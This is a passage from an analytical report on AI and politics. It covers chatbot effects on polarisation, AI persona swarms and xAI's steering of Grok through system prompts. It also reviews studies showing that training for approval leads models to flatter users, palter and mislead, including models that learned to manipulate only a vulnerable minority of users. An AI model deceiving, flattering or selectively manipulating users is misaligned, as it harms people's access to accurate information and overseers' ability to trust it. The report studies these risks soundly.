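In the formula, the gap grows only if the chatbot takes more extreme positions than its users. The formula cannot represent a user at 6 who is told he is right, picks up two new arguments and ends at 6.5. The analysis can therefore show that chatbots' stated positions are milder than those of many voters, but not how voters respond.

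Rosen-Birch also objected to the weights. Burn-Murdoch justified them with a study in *Science*, but the models in that study were instructed to persuade people, and its results do not support a uniform shift of 20% towards whatever view a chatbot expresses. The simulated users were also a problem, because language models tend to be agreeable and may be easier to persuade than people.

Experiments on real people have given mixed results. Conlon and Schwardmann found that advice from a chatbot brought people's decisions closer together on average. *DeliberationBench* (2026) studied 4,088 Americans who talked with language models, and compared the results with those of *deliberative polls*, in which citizens give their opinions before and after discussing an issue with each other. On questions about American politics, the standard deviation of people's views, a measure of how spread out they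 are, fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by 0.11 after conversations with the models. This counts against the moderation argument, although a wider spread need not mean a wider gap between the parties, because people within each party may have come to differ more.

A chatbot designed for the purpose can moderate some opinions. In *Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, an AI that prompted people to set out the arguments for their views moderated extreme positions on one gun policy more than reflective writing did. But because it did this by questioning people, the result gives little support to the idea that ordinary assistants moderate opinion by passing on what experts think.

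Researchers could test the moderation argument by randomly assigning people to get their political information from an ordinary assistant or from their usual sources for several months. The argument would fail for the assistants tested if the people using them ended up more politically divided, or less accurate about the facts, than the other group. The economic part of the argument would fail if an openly partisan assistant won and kept a large share of the market without being better than its rivals in other ways.

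### The risk of everyone agreeing

Some critics fear that the moderation argument is right, and that millions of people will come to share the views of a few models. Suppose five people each consult a different source, each source is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. A majority of the five will be wrong about 6% of the time. If all five switch to one assistant that is right 90% of the time, each of them is better informed, but the majority will be wrong 10% of the time. When the assistant is wrong, all five will be wrong together, so they are unlikely to notice the mistake.

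The shared view may also have a slant. Most of the larger models lean slightly left on average, according to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) report that language models consistently changed the direction of posts on contested topics, even when told to preserve the meaning (*AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*). People who use AI only to tidy their writing could therefore publish opinions slightly different from their own.

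American television in the 1960s is a precedent. On a typical evening, about 90% of viewers watched the news on one of three networks, all of which relied heavily on official sources, according to Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026). The public broadly agreed on the facts and trusted its institutions, which also helped the government wage a war based on lies.

Defenders of convergence can reply that the five independent sources do not exist in practice. People who follow the same partisan broadcasters already make the same mistakes, and an assistant that is usually right would be an improvement for them. Users can also ask an assistant for the best case against its own answer, which television viewers cannot do with a broadcast. Assistants that search the web can correct themselves quickly, as several did in the Texas Senate race after fact-checkers debunked the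 accusation against a candidate.

Switching between assistants may not give much of a second opinion, since *DeliberationBench* found no significant overall differences in how different models affected people's views. The Texas correction also depended on journalists, so the reply holds only while people other than the assistants' makers keep checking facts and publishing what they find.

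## The case that the danger lies in the people directing the AI

Some people worry more about deliberate use of AI to deceive than about what goes wrong in training. A company may want to fix an assistant that has learned to flatter people unintentionally, but a campaign that deceives voters on purpose will try not to get caught.

Take again the invented city where residents wrongly believe that crime has doubled. AI could spread that belief in three ways:

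| Cause | What happens | Who wants the falsehood | Effect of a more obedient model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Misuse* | A campaign has a model write posts by made-up residents who say crime has doubled | The campaign | More harm |
| *Owner steering* | The company behind an assistant tells it to distrust the official crime figures | The company | More harm |
| *Drift* | Raters prefer answers that agree with them, and training makes such answers common | Nobody | Less harm, if the company has asked for accuracy |

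A developer who learned to make models do exactly as they are told would fix drift, but would also make the models more useful to a political campaign or to an owner who wants to steer what they say.

### Counterfeit neighbours

In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed organisation, ran an influence operation on Twitter. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers later found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues attribute these results partly to the cost and slowness of human staff, and argue that AI could remove those limits.

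They define a *malicious AI swarm* as a group of AI agents, programs that act largely on their own, with five properties. The agents keep their identities and memories, pursue a shared aim in varied words and tones, adjust to people's reactions as they come in, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

Older bots mostly repeated a message until a platform's ranking system picked it up, and platforms caught them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. Personas in an AI swarm could each have their own slang, photograph and posting hours. They could identify vulnerable communities, join them, test many versions of a message and spread the ones that worked. They could also stay for years, since they cost little to run.

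Schroeder and colleagues say the main danger is a false impression that many people agree. Suppose a resident hears a rumour that the mayor hid a report, and thinks it 50% likely to be true. Five members of her local Facebook group then say it is true. If each judged independently, and would say so 70% of the time for a true rumour and 30% of the time for a false one, she should now be about 99% sure (odds of (0.7/0.3)^5, or about 69 to 1). But if one operator runs all five accounts and would have posted the same thing either way, her estimate should stay at 50%.

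The argument that the public already has more falsehood than it wants only partly applies to a swarm. Instead of inventing a new story, a swarm can make it seem that people's neighbours believe an old one, and it can reach people who never went looking for that story. But its personas still have to be accepted by the group, and the 2016 operation shows how easily propaganda can fail to reach most of the public.

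Whether an AI swarm divides people would depend on its operator. Schroeder and colleagues describe swarms that fake agreement across party lines, and others that tell each community a different story to keep the communities apart. They also expect swarms to harass politicians and journalists, some of whom may withdraw from public life. An operator who wants people to distrust whatever they read might benefit even if the swarm is exposed.

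Much of this is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues cite deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, laboratory experiments in which models changed firmly held beliefs, and a pro-Kremlin network that seems to publish mainly for the programs that collect text for AI models. None of these is a swarm with all five properties, and they call their account of the harms "conditional claims that may materialize". Nine months later, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which looks at the risks in Africa, still called swarms "a plausible near-future escalation".

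### Can a cheap model stay in character?

A swarm needs personas that remain believable from one conversation to the next. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether small models that run on ordinary hardware could maintain such personas. He had each of four models play eight political characters, from far left to far right, and reply to 180 posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In half of the 11,520 replies, the character had to answer someone else's counter-argument.

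The models stayed in character well, with median scores of 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5, and never refused. The character affected the results more than the model did. Arguing made the extreme characters more extreme. Depending on the model, 42% to 64% of their replies to the original post counted as strongly ideological, compared with 69% to 85% of their replies to a counter-argument. People who argue with such an account could therefore draw out its harshest rhetoric for everyone else to read.

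However, one of the four models did all the grading. No person rated the replies, and Olejnik did not test whether they would persuade anyone. He also concludes that extreme characters are easier to maintain than moderate ones. But forceful rhetoric makes up 30% of his score for ideological adherence, which puts a calm moderate at a disadvantage.

Olejnik suggests that unusual consistency could reveal automated accounts. But a devoted partisan may be just as consistent, and the study did not include real people, so the idea still needs to be tested against them. His finding that many small models can produce propaganda is more troubling for anyone who hopes to stop it by restricting access to the best models.

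### Grok and its instructions

An owner who steers an assistant doesn't need fake accounts, because the public already comes to it with questions. The best-documented case is Grok, which Musk's company xAI makes and which answers users publicly on his platform X. Grok's answers depend partly on a *system prompt*, instructions that xAI puts in front of every conversation. xAI can rewrite them quickly and cheaply, without retraining the model.

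In February 2025, users noticed a line in Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line without asking anyone. The company removed it.

On 14 May, Grok began talking about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that the change had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts and monitor Grok around the clock. SpaceDaily noted that Musk himself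 had accused South African leaders of pushing for such a genocide.

xAI made the next changes openly. In June, Grok said that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. In early July, the company told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. It also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to mention this to users, according to MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the directive on 8 July, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported, but brought back a prompt allowing politically incorrect answers a week later.

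Chatbots give varied replies to the same question, so a few shocking screenshots can't show what effect a prompt had. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a better test, in which the newspaper's reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the successive prompts xAI had used. By 11 July, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right. When asked which side had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say under a May prompt, but under a July prompt it said the left had been linked to more incidents. A version for businesses, which runs without those prompts, gave much more neutral answers, so the prompts probably caused most of the slant.

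Some of the changes concerned opinions, which no fact-checker could mark wrong. Grok once named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. According to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, one of his own concerns. An owner can therefore push users towards his views without making the assistant less truthful.

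Musk's views also influenced Grok's answers in a way that xAI said it had not intended. When users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could match them. xAI explained this in a statement, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, and instructed Grok to rely on independent analysis. This looks more like an accident than deliberate steering, but users still received the owner's opinions.

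In March 2026, Musk and xAI were promoting the new Grok 4.20 as less "politically correct" than its rivals (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). Later that year, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3, using scripted users who differed only in their randomly assigned politics. On abortion, the newer version still accommodated conservatives but now gave liberals centrist answers instead of accommodating them. Its average position had stayed flat, so an ordinary test for bias would have missed the change. Outsiders usually can't tell whether such a change came from training, a prompt or a filter, so they can't tell whether anyone intended it.

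### How much control does an owner have?

Musk did not get everything he wanted from Grok. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the New York Times as reporting that, by 11 July 2025, about a third of Grok's answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models don't precisely understand their system prompts. A short instruction to be politically incorrect can therefore have effects its author didn't consider.

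Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model, gives another reason to doubt that Musk simply dictates its politics. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's, using a program that estimates which side the author of each sentence supports. In February 2026, Grokipedia's version was the more conservative for 89% of Republicans but only 53% of Democrats. That looks like favouritism, but for the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, Koch and Posztos found a different pattern by November:

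shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

The ideology scale runs from roughly −1 (very liberal) to +1 (very conservative). A Republican at +0.5 moves 0.18 to the right, while a Democrat at −0.5 moves 0.05 to the left. Democrats to the left of about −0.3 move left and the others move right, so their average hardly changes.

Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. They found no detectable extra shift for Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent heavily (0.172, against 0.156 in similar races), though they had only 27 and 31 politicians to compare. The program also can't distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's positions. And the constant in the formula, 0.067, is a shift to the right, so the owner's politics may still have played some part. But if Koch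 and Posztos are right about the supporters' voice, Grokipedia could give readers a more polarised picture of politics without anyone having asked for it.

### Whose objective is at fault

People who blame training objectives, a position often called the alignment view, think the problem is the gap between what a company wants and what it trains for. But in cases of misuse and owner steering, the people directing the AI want the outcome that harms the public. An assistant can do exactly what its owner wants and still be *misaligned* with everyone else, in the sense that it pursues an objective they don't share.

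If drift were the problem, better-informed raters would make an assistant more truthful, but they can't stop an owner from rewriting the prompt afterwards or a campaign from running its own model. Steering by owners calls for published prompts and for outsiders to repeat the same political tests on every release. Timoneda points out that no external check on the political content of these systems currently exists.

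Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to counter swarms by monitoring continuously for coordinated behaviour, subject to public audits, and want governments to disrupt the trade in paid manipulation. Platforms would judge whether accounts were authentic and independent, so nobody would have to rule on what is true. They expect resistance because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that platforms profit from, and because domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading claims.

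Both views apply when a company trains a model to persuade. The company may only want to sell subscriptions, but a propagandist can use the same skill, and research that Olejnik cites found that further training could make even a small model highly persuasive, though somewhat less accurate. A swarm that kept whichever messages drew the most engagement would also be optimising for a proxy, and its messages might drift from what its operator wanted people to believe towards whatever made them angry. Owners can also ask for conspiracy theories and engagement together. According to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*, xAI's prompt for one Grok character, a "crazy conspiracist", included an instruction to keep the user engaged.

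Flattery that arises through drift can also become a deliberate choice. All six systems in Timoneda's experiment agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, but on abortion one mirrored every user, another refused every user, and Grok accommodated only conservatives. Timoneda infers that restraint on politics is a policy. If companies can switch off political flattery, a company that knows its system flatters users and allows it to continue is responsible for the result, even if it never asked for the flattery.

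### Evidence that would count against it

None of the reports on Grok measured whether its answers changed anyone's mind. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to use either the steered version or the one without political instructions for several months. If both groups ended up with the same beliefs, the slant would matter much less than its critics fear.

The claim that deliberate steering matters more than unintended drift would be wrong if assistants whose owners had no political aims misled people as much as steered ones. The business version of Grok supports the claim so far, but it is a single product from a company with an unusually political owner.

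Testing the swarm argument would require data that only the platforms hold. If investigators found that swarms had been active in some communities for months, but that people there thought no differently from people in similar communities without swarms, swarms would look no more effective than the Russian operation of 2016. Finding no swarms at all would be weaker evidence, because a good swarm is supposed to escape notice. Those who warn of swarms should say in advance what traces one would leave. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* lists some candidates for researchers to define, including persistence, coordination and the division of tasks between accounts.

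## Does training for approval make models less truthful?

According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that sycophancy was widespread in commercial assistants, and that people and reward models often preferred a sycophantic answer if it was well written. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that an imperfect reward taught a model to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model became more accurate, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate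 them while behaving properly with everyone else.

Two experiments from 2025 give a better idea of how much truthfulness a model can lose.

### A shop assistant that says yes

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for it in a simulated online shop. A customer wants a particular feature, such as an OLED screen on a television. He can see the prices of three products but not their features, so he asks the assistant, which has the product data.

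In each of 1,200 scenarios, Liang and colleagues created three versions of the data for the cheapest product. The feature the customer wanted was present in one version, absent in another and unspecified in the third. They chose the cheapest product because the customer would be most pleased to hear that it had the feature. Another language model then recorded what the assistant had claimed about the feature in its reply.

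They compared two of Meta's openly available models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training for customer satisfaction. The table gives the share of replies claiming that the product had the feature:

| Product data | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
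| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

If the three versions are equally common, the data supported 73% of Llama-3-8b's claims that a product had the feature before the model was trained (87.5 out of 87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8), but only 39% afterwards. A customer who ignored the assistant and assumed that every product had the feature would do almost as well, at 33%.

Liang and colleagues conclude that training increases false claims most when the assistant lacks information. The odds of a false claim did rise more when the data did not specify the feature (about 21-fold) than when the feature was absent (16-fold). But the rate of false claims rose about fourfold in the first case and almost sixfold in the second, so the conclusion depends on the choice of measure. After training, the assistant was very unreliable in both cases.

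### Beliefs and statements

An assistant might make false claims because training has confused it, or because it no longer reports what it has stored. To tell these apart, Liang and colleagues put each question to the model in multiple-choice form as well. They treated the probability it gave to a statement being true as its belief, *p*, and compared this with what it told the customer. Their *Bullshit Index* (BI) measures how weakly the two are related:

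BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief for statements the model claimed were true, and μ₀ is the average for statements it claimed were false. σ is the standard deviation of all beliefs, and q is the share of statements the model claimed were true. The result, r, is the correlation between beliefs and claims.

For example, suppose a model puts the chance that a product has a feature at 90% for each of five products and 10% for each of five others. If it claims the feature for the first five and denies it for the other five, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it also claims the feature for four of the other five, μ₁ is 0.54, μ₀ is 0.1, σ is 0.4 and q is 0.9, so r is about 0.33 and the index is about 0.67.

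After training, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The trained model claimed much more often that products had certain features, even when its multiple-choice answers gave those features a low probability. Liang and colleagues infer that training mainly made the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. If they are right, the assistant became less honest as well as less truthful, in this report's terms, and better product data would not solve the problem.

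The inference depends on treating a multiple-choice probability as a belief, which is convenient but debatable. The index also counts only the size of the correlation, so a model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would score 0, the same as a perfectly honest one. A model that said yes to everything would have no score, because μ₀ would be undefined.

Liang and colleagues also report very high scores for two commercial models of the time, 0.952 for GPT-4o mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the scenarios included only products with known faults. The models' beliefs may therefore have varied little, in which case noise can easily hide any link between beliefs and claims. The correlations printed beside the scores are also ten times too large to produce them, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.

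### Approval before and after the facts

The trained models came from an earlier experiment, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and supplied the preferences, including 10,000 comparisons for training. Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained on another model's judgements can learn to exploit that model's weaknesses. People might have been harder to fool, or fooled by different things.

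But the experiment included a useful comparison. In one version, the simulated customer judged the service straight after the conversation. In the other, it first learned something about how the purchase had turned out. Two hundred people then tried assistants trained in these two ways, and rated them both before and after finding out whether what they had bought met their requirements:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
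|---|---|---|
| People's first rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On the benefit scale, 1 means getting a suitable product at the lowest available price, 0 means buying nothing, and −1 means buying an unsuitable product. On average, customers of the assistant trained on immediate ratings would have been better off buying nothing, but at first they were just as satisfied as the other customers.

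Training on approval therefore does much less damage when people give their approval after learning the facts. Shoppers usually learn the facts when the television arrives. But people often don't find out that a political claim, such as the one about the crime figures, was false, so their approval will usually resemble the immediate ratings.

After training, the most harmful technique was *paltering*, which means misleading someone with literally true statements. For example, an assistant might describe an investment fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risk. An audit that counted only false statements would miss this. A paltering reply lowered the customer's benefit by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 afterwards, when an unsupported claim lowered it by 0.53.

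The shop results are limited evidence about politics. The models were small, with base versions from 2023 and 2024, and the training rewarded only customer satisfaction, whereas a company would usually reward accuracy as well. The damage was also smaller outside the shop. On political questions, paltering, unsupported claims, vague wording and empty rhetoric became 4% to 10% more common, compared with 27% to 58% in the shop. Even these figures are uncertain, because people in a validation study barely agreed on which replies contained such language. In *RLHS*, the model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700 on a general test of sycophancy, against 0.685 before training.

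### Competing for an audience

El and Zou studied models that compete for an audience. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, each with about eight billion parameters, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from congressional candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

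A model wrote two messages about the same item, and GPT-4o mini, playing 20 people with different biographies, said what each person thought of them and which one they preferred. In *rejection fine-tuning*, El and Zou trained the model to imitate whichever message the majority preferred. In a second method, *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout. Another model, GPT-4o, then looked for problems in the test messages:

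| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
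| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

El and Zou use "disinformation" for fabricated content, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. In one of their examples, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died.

The relative increases sound more alarming than the absolute ones. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, but from such a low starting point that more than 95% of its posts still passed the check. Llama's posts became more accurate with the same training, even though the simulated audience also preferred them.

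The abstract makes the trade-off between success and truthfulness look neater than it was, because it pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from a different training method. The 6.3% comes from rejection fine-tuning, after which Llama's pitches won 56.3% of comparisons with the untrained model's, but misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise comes from training with text feedback, after which Llama's pitches won 55.9% of comparisons.

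The election figures combine results from two models and two training methods. The 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama with text feedback, while the increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4% in vote share. Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2% and its populism by 8.5%. The social media figures all come from Qwen with text feedback, but they leave out Llama's improvement.

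### How much of this is chance?

With 1,024 messages in each test, many of the increases amount to only a few messages. The number of Llama's sales pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 23 to 27 with text feedback, which could easily be chance. Its election disinformation rose from about 52 statements to 66, which is suggestive but weak evidence. Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, much more than chance would normally produce. El and Zou had GPT-4o grade the messages three times, which shows how consistent the grader was but not how much the results would vary if they trained the models again.

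A repeat of the experiment used an audience defined by age, income and other demographic details instead of biographies. The untrained models had not yet learned from either audience, so their error rates should differ only by chance between the two experiments. Qwen's rate of social media disinformation was 1.66% in the first experiment and 2.70% in the second, while Llama's was 7.78% and about 5.7%. Llama's improvement to 5.53% after training in the first experiment may therefore be due in large part to an unusually bad starting sample.

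With the demographic audience, election disinformation did not increase on average. Qwen's social media disinformation rose again with text feedback, to 4.79%, but fell slightly with rejection fine-tuning. Populism increased in every combination of the two models, two methods and two audiences. El and Zou use "populism" to mean rhetoric that sets "us" against "them". Such rhetoric need not contain any false statement, so their most consistent finding supports the worry about division more than the worry about truthfulness.

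El and Zou tested only the sales task on people. Participants compared product descriptions written by Llama before and after training with text feedback, and chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that training with simulated customers can make a model's descriptions more appealing to real ones. But participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. Voters might react differently to a fabricated claim that an opponent or a journalist could expose, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users can use outside knowledge to penalise fabrications.

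When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the company's safeguards rejected the election task. El and Zou report no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement. A political campaign could avoid the restriction by using an open model, as they did in their experiment.

### Where else sycophancy comes from

Both experiments show that training for approval can make a model less truthful, but they don't establish that this training explains the sycophancy of ordinary assistants, which might have learned to agree with people before anyone rated their answers.

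Between learning to predict text and preference training, of which RLHF is one form, an assistant usually learns to imitate example answers, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*. Yang and colleagues tested three families of small open models whose developers had released a version from every stage. In one test, they argued with a model after it had answered a question correctly, and recorded how often it switched to a wrong answer. In another, a user gave an opinion, and they recorded how often the model took the same side:

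| Test | Model | After learning to predict text | After example answers | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Takes the user's side | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
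| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Preference training made two of the three models less likely to abandon a correct answer. Across three tests, the third of which measured flattery in personal advice, it increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy in each model. For every model, the four training datasets that activated this pattern most strongly consisted of example answers.

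The results for OLMo 3 are particularly hard to explain by training for approval alone. The model's tendency to take the user's side rose by 2.2 points during preference training, then by 11.7 in the last stage, when its developers rewarded answers that a program could verify. Rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems evidently doesn't guarantee independence on questions of opinion.

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may contribute more to sycophancy than people's preferences do. But if the example answers came from an older assistant that had been trained for approval, people's preferences would have influenced the new model indirectly. The preference data for these research models may also be quite different from the ratings a company collects from its users. The result is therefore better evidence of where sycophancy comes from in these models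 than of what would happen if a company trained heavily on user ratings.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, help explain why studies disagree about the source of sycophancy. They tested 13 versions of small models and separated two kinds of sycophancy. One is accepting a wrong suggestion that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every model did this to some extent before any assistant training, and was swayed more by a professor's suggestion than by an unreliable person's. Giving experts more weight may be partly sensible, since they usually know more, but it can lead a model to accept a confident user's mistake.

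The other kind is giving up an answer when the user objects without offering a reason ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right"). Models that had only learned to predict text mostly kept their answers. All the later versions gave up their answers more often, including those with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. Yang and colleagues found instead that models were most likely to give up an answer before any assistant training, but the objections in that study became stronger over several rounds and included arguments and citations.

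Counting changed answers can also be misleading. Yao and colleagues measure a model's lead, the natural logarithm of the probability it gives its own answer divided by the probability it gives the suggested one. They then measure how much a suggestion reduces that lead:

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

Suppose one model assigns 80% probability to its own answer and 10% to the answer a user suggests, a lead of about 2.1 on a log scale (ln 8). Another assigns them 50% and 25%, a lead of about 0.7 (ln 2). If the user's suggestion influences both models equally, reducing each lead by 1, only the second changes its answer. Training tends to make models more confident, so a finished assistant may change its answers less often without being any less deferential.

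### Assistants that people use

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In early May, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its usual tests and a trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

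This episode supports the laboratory findings more directly than any study of small models, because a company trained a widely used assistant on its users' approval and got more flattery. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much the ratings contributed. The company also didn't publish a measurement of how many more false statements the model made. The quick withdrawal supports the earlier suggestion that market pressure can prevent the most blatant sycophancy.

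Training a model to have a pleasant manner can also make it less truthful, even if developers use no ratings. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports an experiment in which five models were trained to give warmer answers. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they became more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad. This fits the finding that example answers can teach sycophancy. A company that chose a warm style because customers like it would still be sacrificing accuracy for approval, but through a decision by its staff rather than through a reward model.

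The instructions a company gives an assistant also affect its truthfulness, as they did with Grok. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues told assistants to serve both the user and a company with interests of its own. Unsupported claims rose by 26.1% for GPT-4o mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no further training. On political questions, adding a left-wing or right-wing viewpoint to the prompt increased paltering (misleading people with selectively true statements) by Llama-3.3-70b from 0% to 19% of its answers. These models are now old, and the results don't show that earlier training for approval caused these responses.

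### What would settle it

The laboratory experiments probably overstate the damage in one respect, because they rewarded accuracy only when it won the audience's approval, while commercial developers also use fact-based rewards, safety training and tests before release. Small models may also produce crude falsehoods because they can't write accurate answers that people like.

Scale could also make the problem worse, because companies can collect far more feedback than these experiments used, and more capable models may be better at choosing whom to mislead, as Evans and colleagues feared. Williams and Carroll's models already behaved differently with a small vulnerable minority. An average accuracy score could hide that, because misleading only 2% of users would lower it by at most two percentage points.

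The evidence makes it likely that training for approval reduces truthfulness when raters can't check the answer and little else in the training rewards accuracy. There is much weaker evidence that the effect is large in current commercial assistants. Sycophancy in a finished assistant is not enough to show a large effect, because Yang and colleagues found plenty of sycophancy before preference training began.

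A developer could start with the comparison suggested earlier, between a copy of a model trained on users' approval and one trained on checked accuracy. To find out how much approval matters in commercial assistants, the developer would also need a copy trained on the mixture of rewards it actually uses, and one with no preference training. All the copies should start from the same large model, after it has learned from example answers. The developer should train each kind more than once, since El and Zou's results show how easily random variation can be mistaken for an effect.

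Outside researchers would then count false statements and true but misleading answers separately, and report the results for supporters of each party and for users who don't mention their politics. If all the copies misled people equally, including the one with no preference training, researchers should look for the cause in the text and example answers the copies had learned from. If the copy trained on approval misled people but the one trained on the company's mixture did not, training on approval would still be a hazard, but the company would have learned to control it.

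## Does more persuasive AI become less accurate?

Training a model for approval doesn't necessarily make it persuasive, because people can like an agreeable answer without changing their minds. A political campaign would want to train for persuasion directly, by rewarding a model for how far it moves people's opinions. False claims can earn this reward, just as they can earn users' approval.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the difference between the two groups' final ratings is the model's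 persuasive effect.

On average, the conversations lasted nine minutes and moved people by 9.4 points. Talking with GPT-4o persuaded people 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

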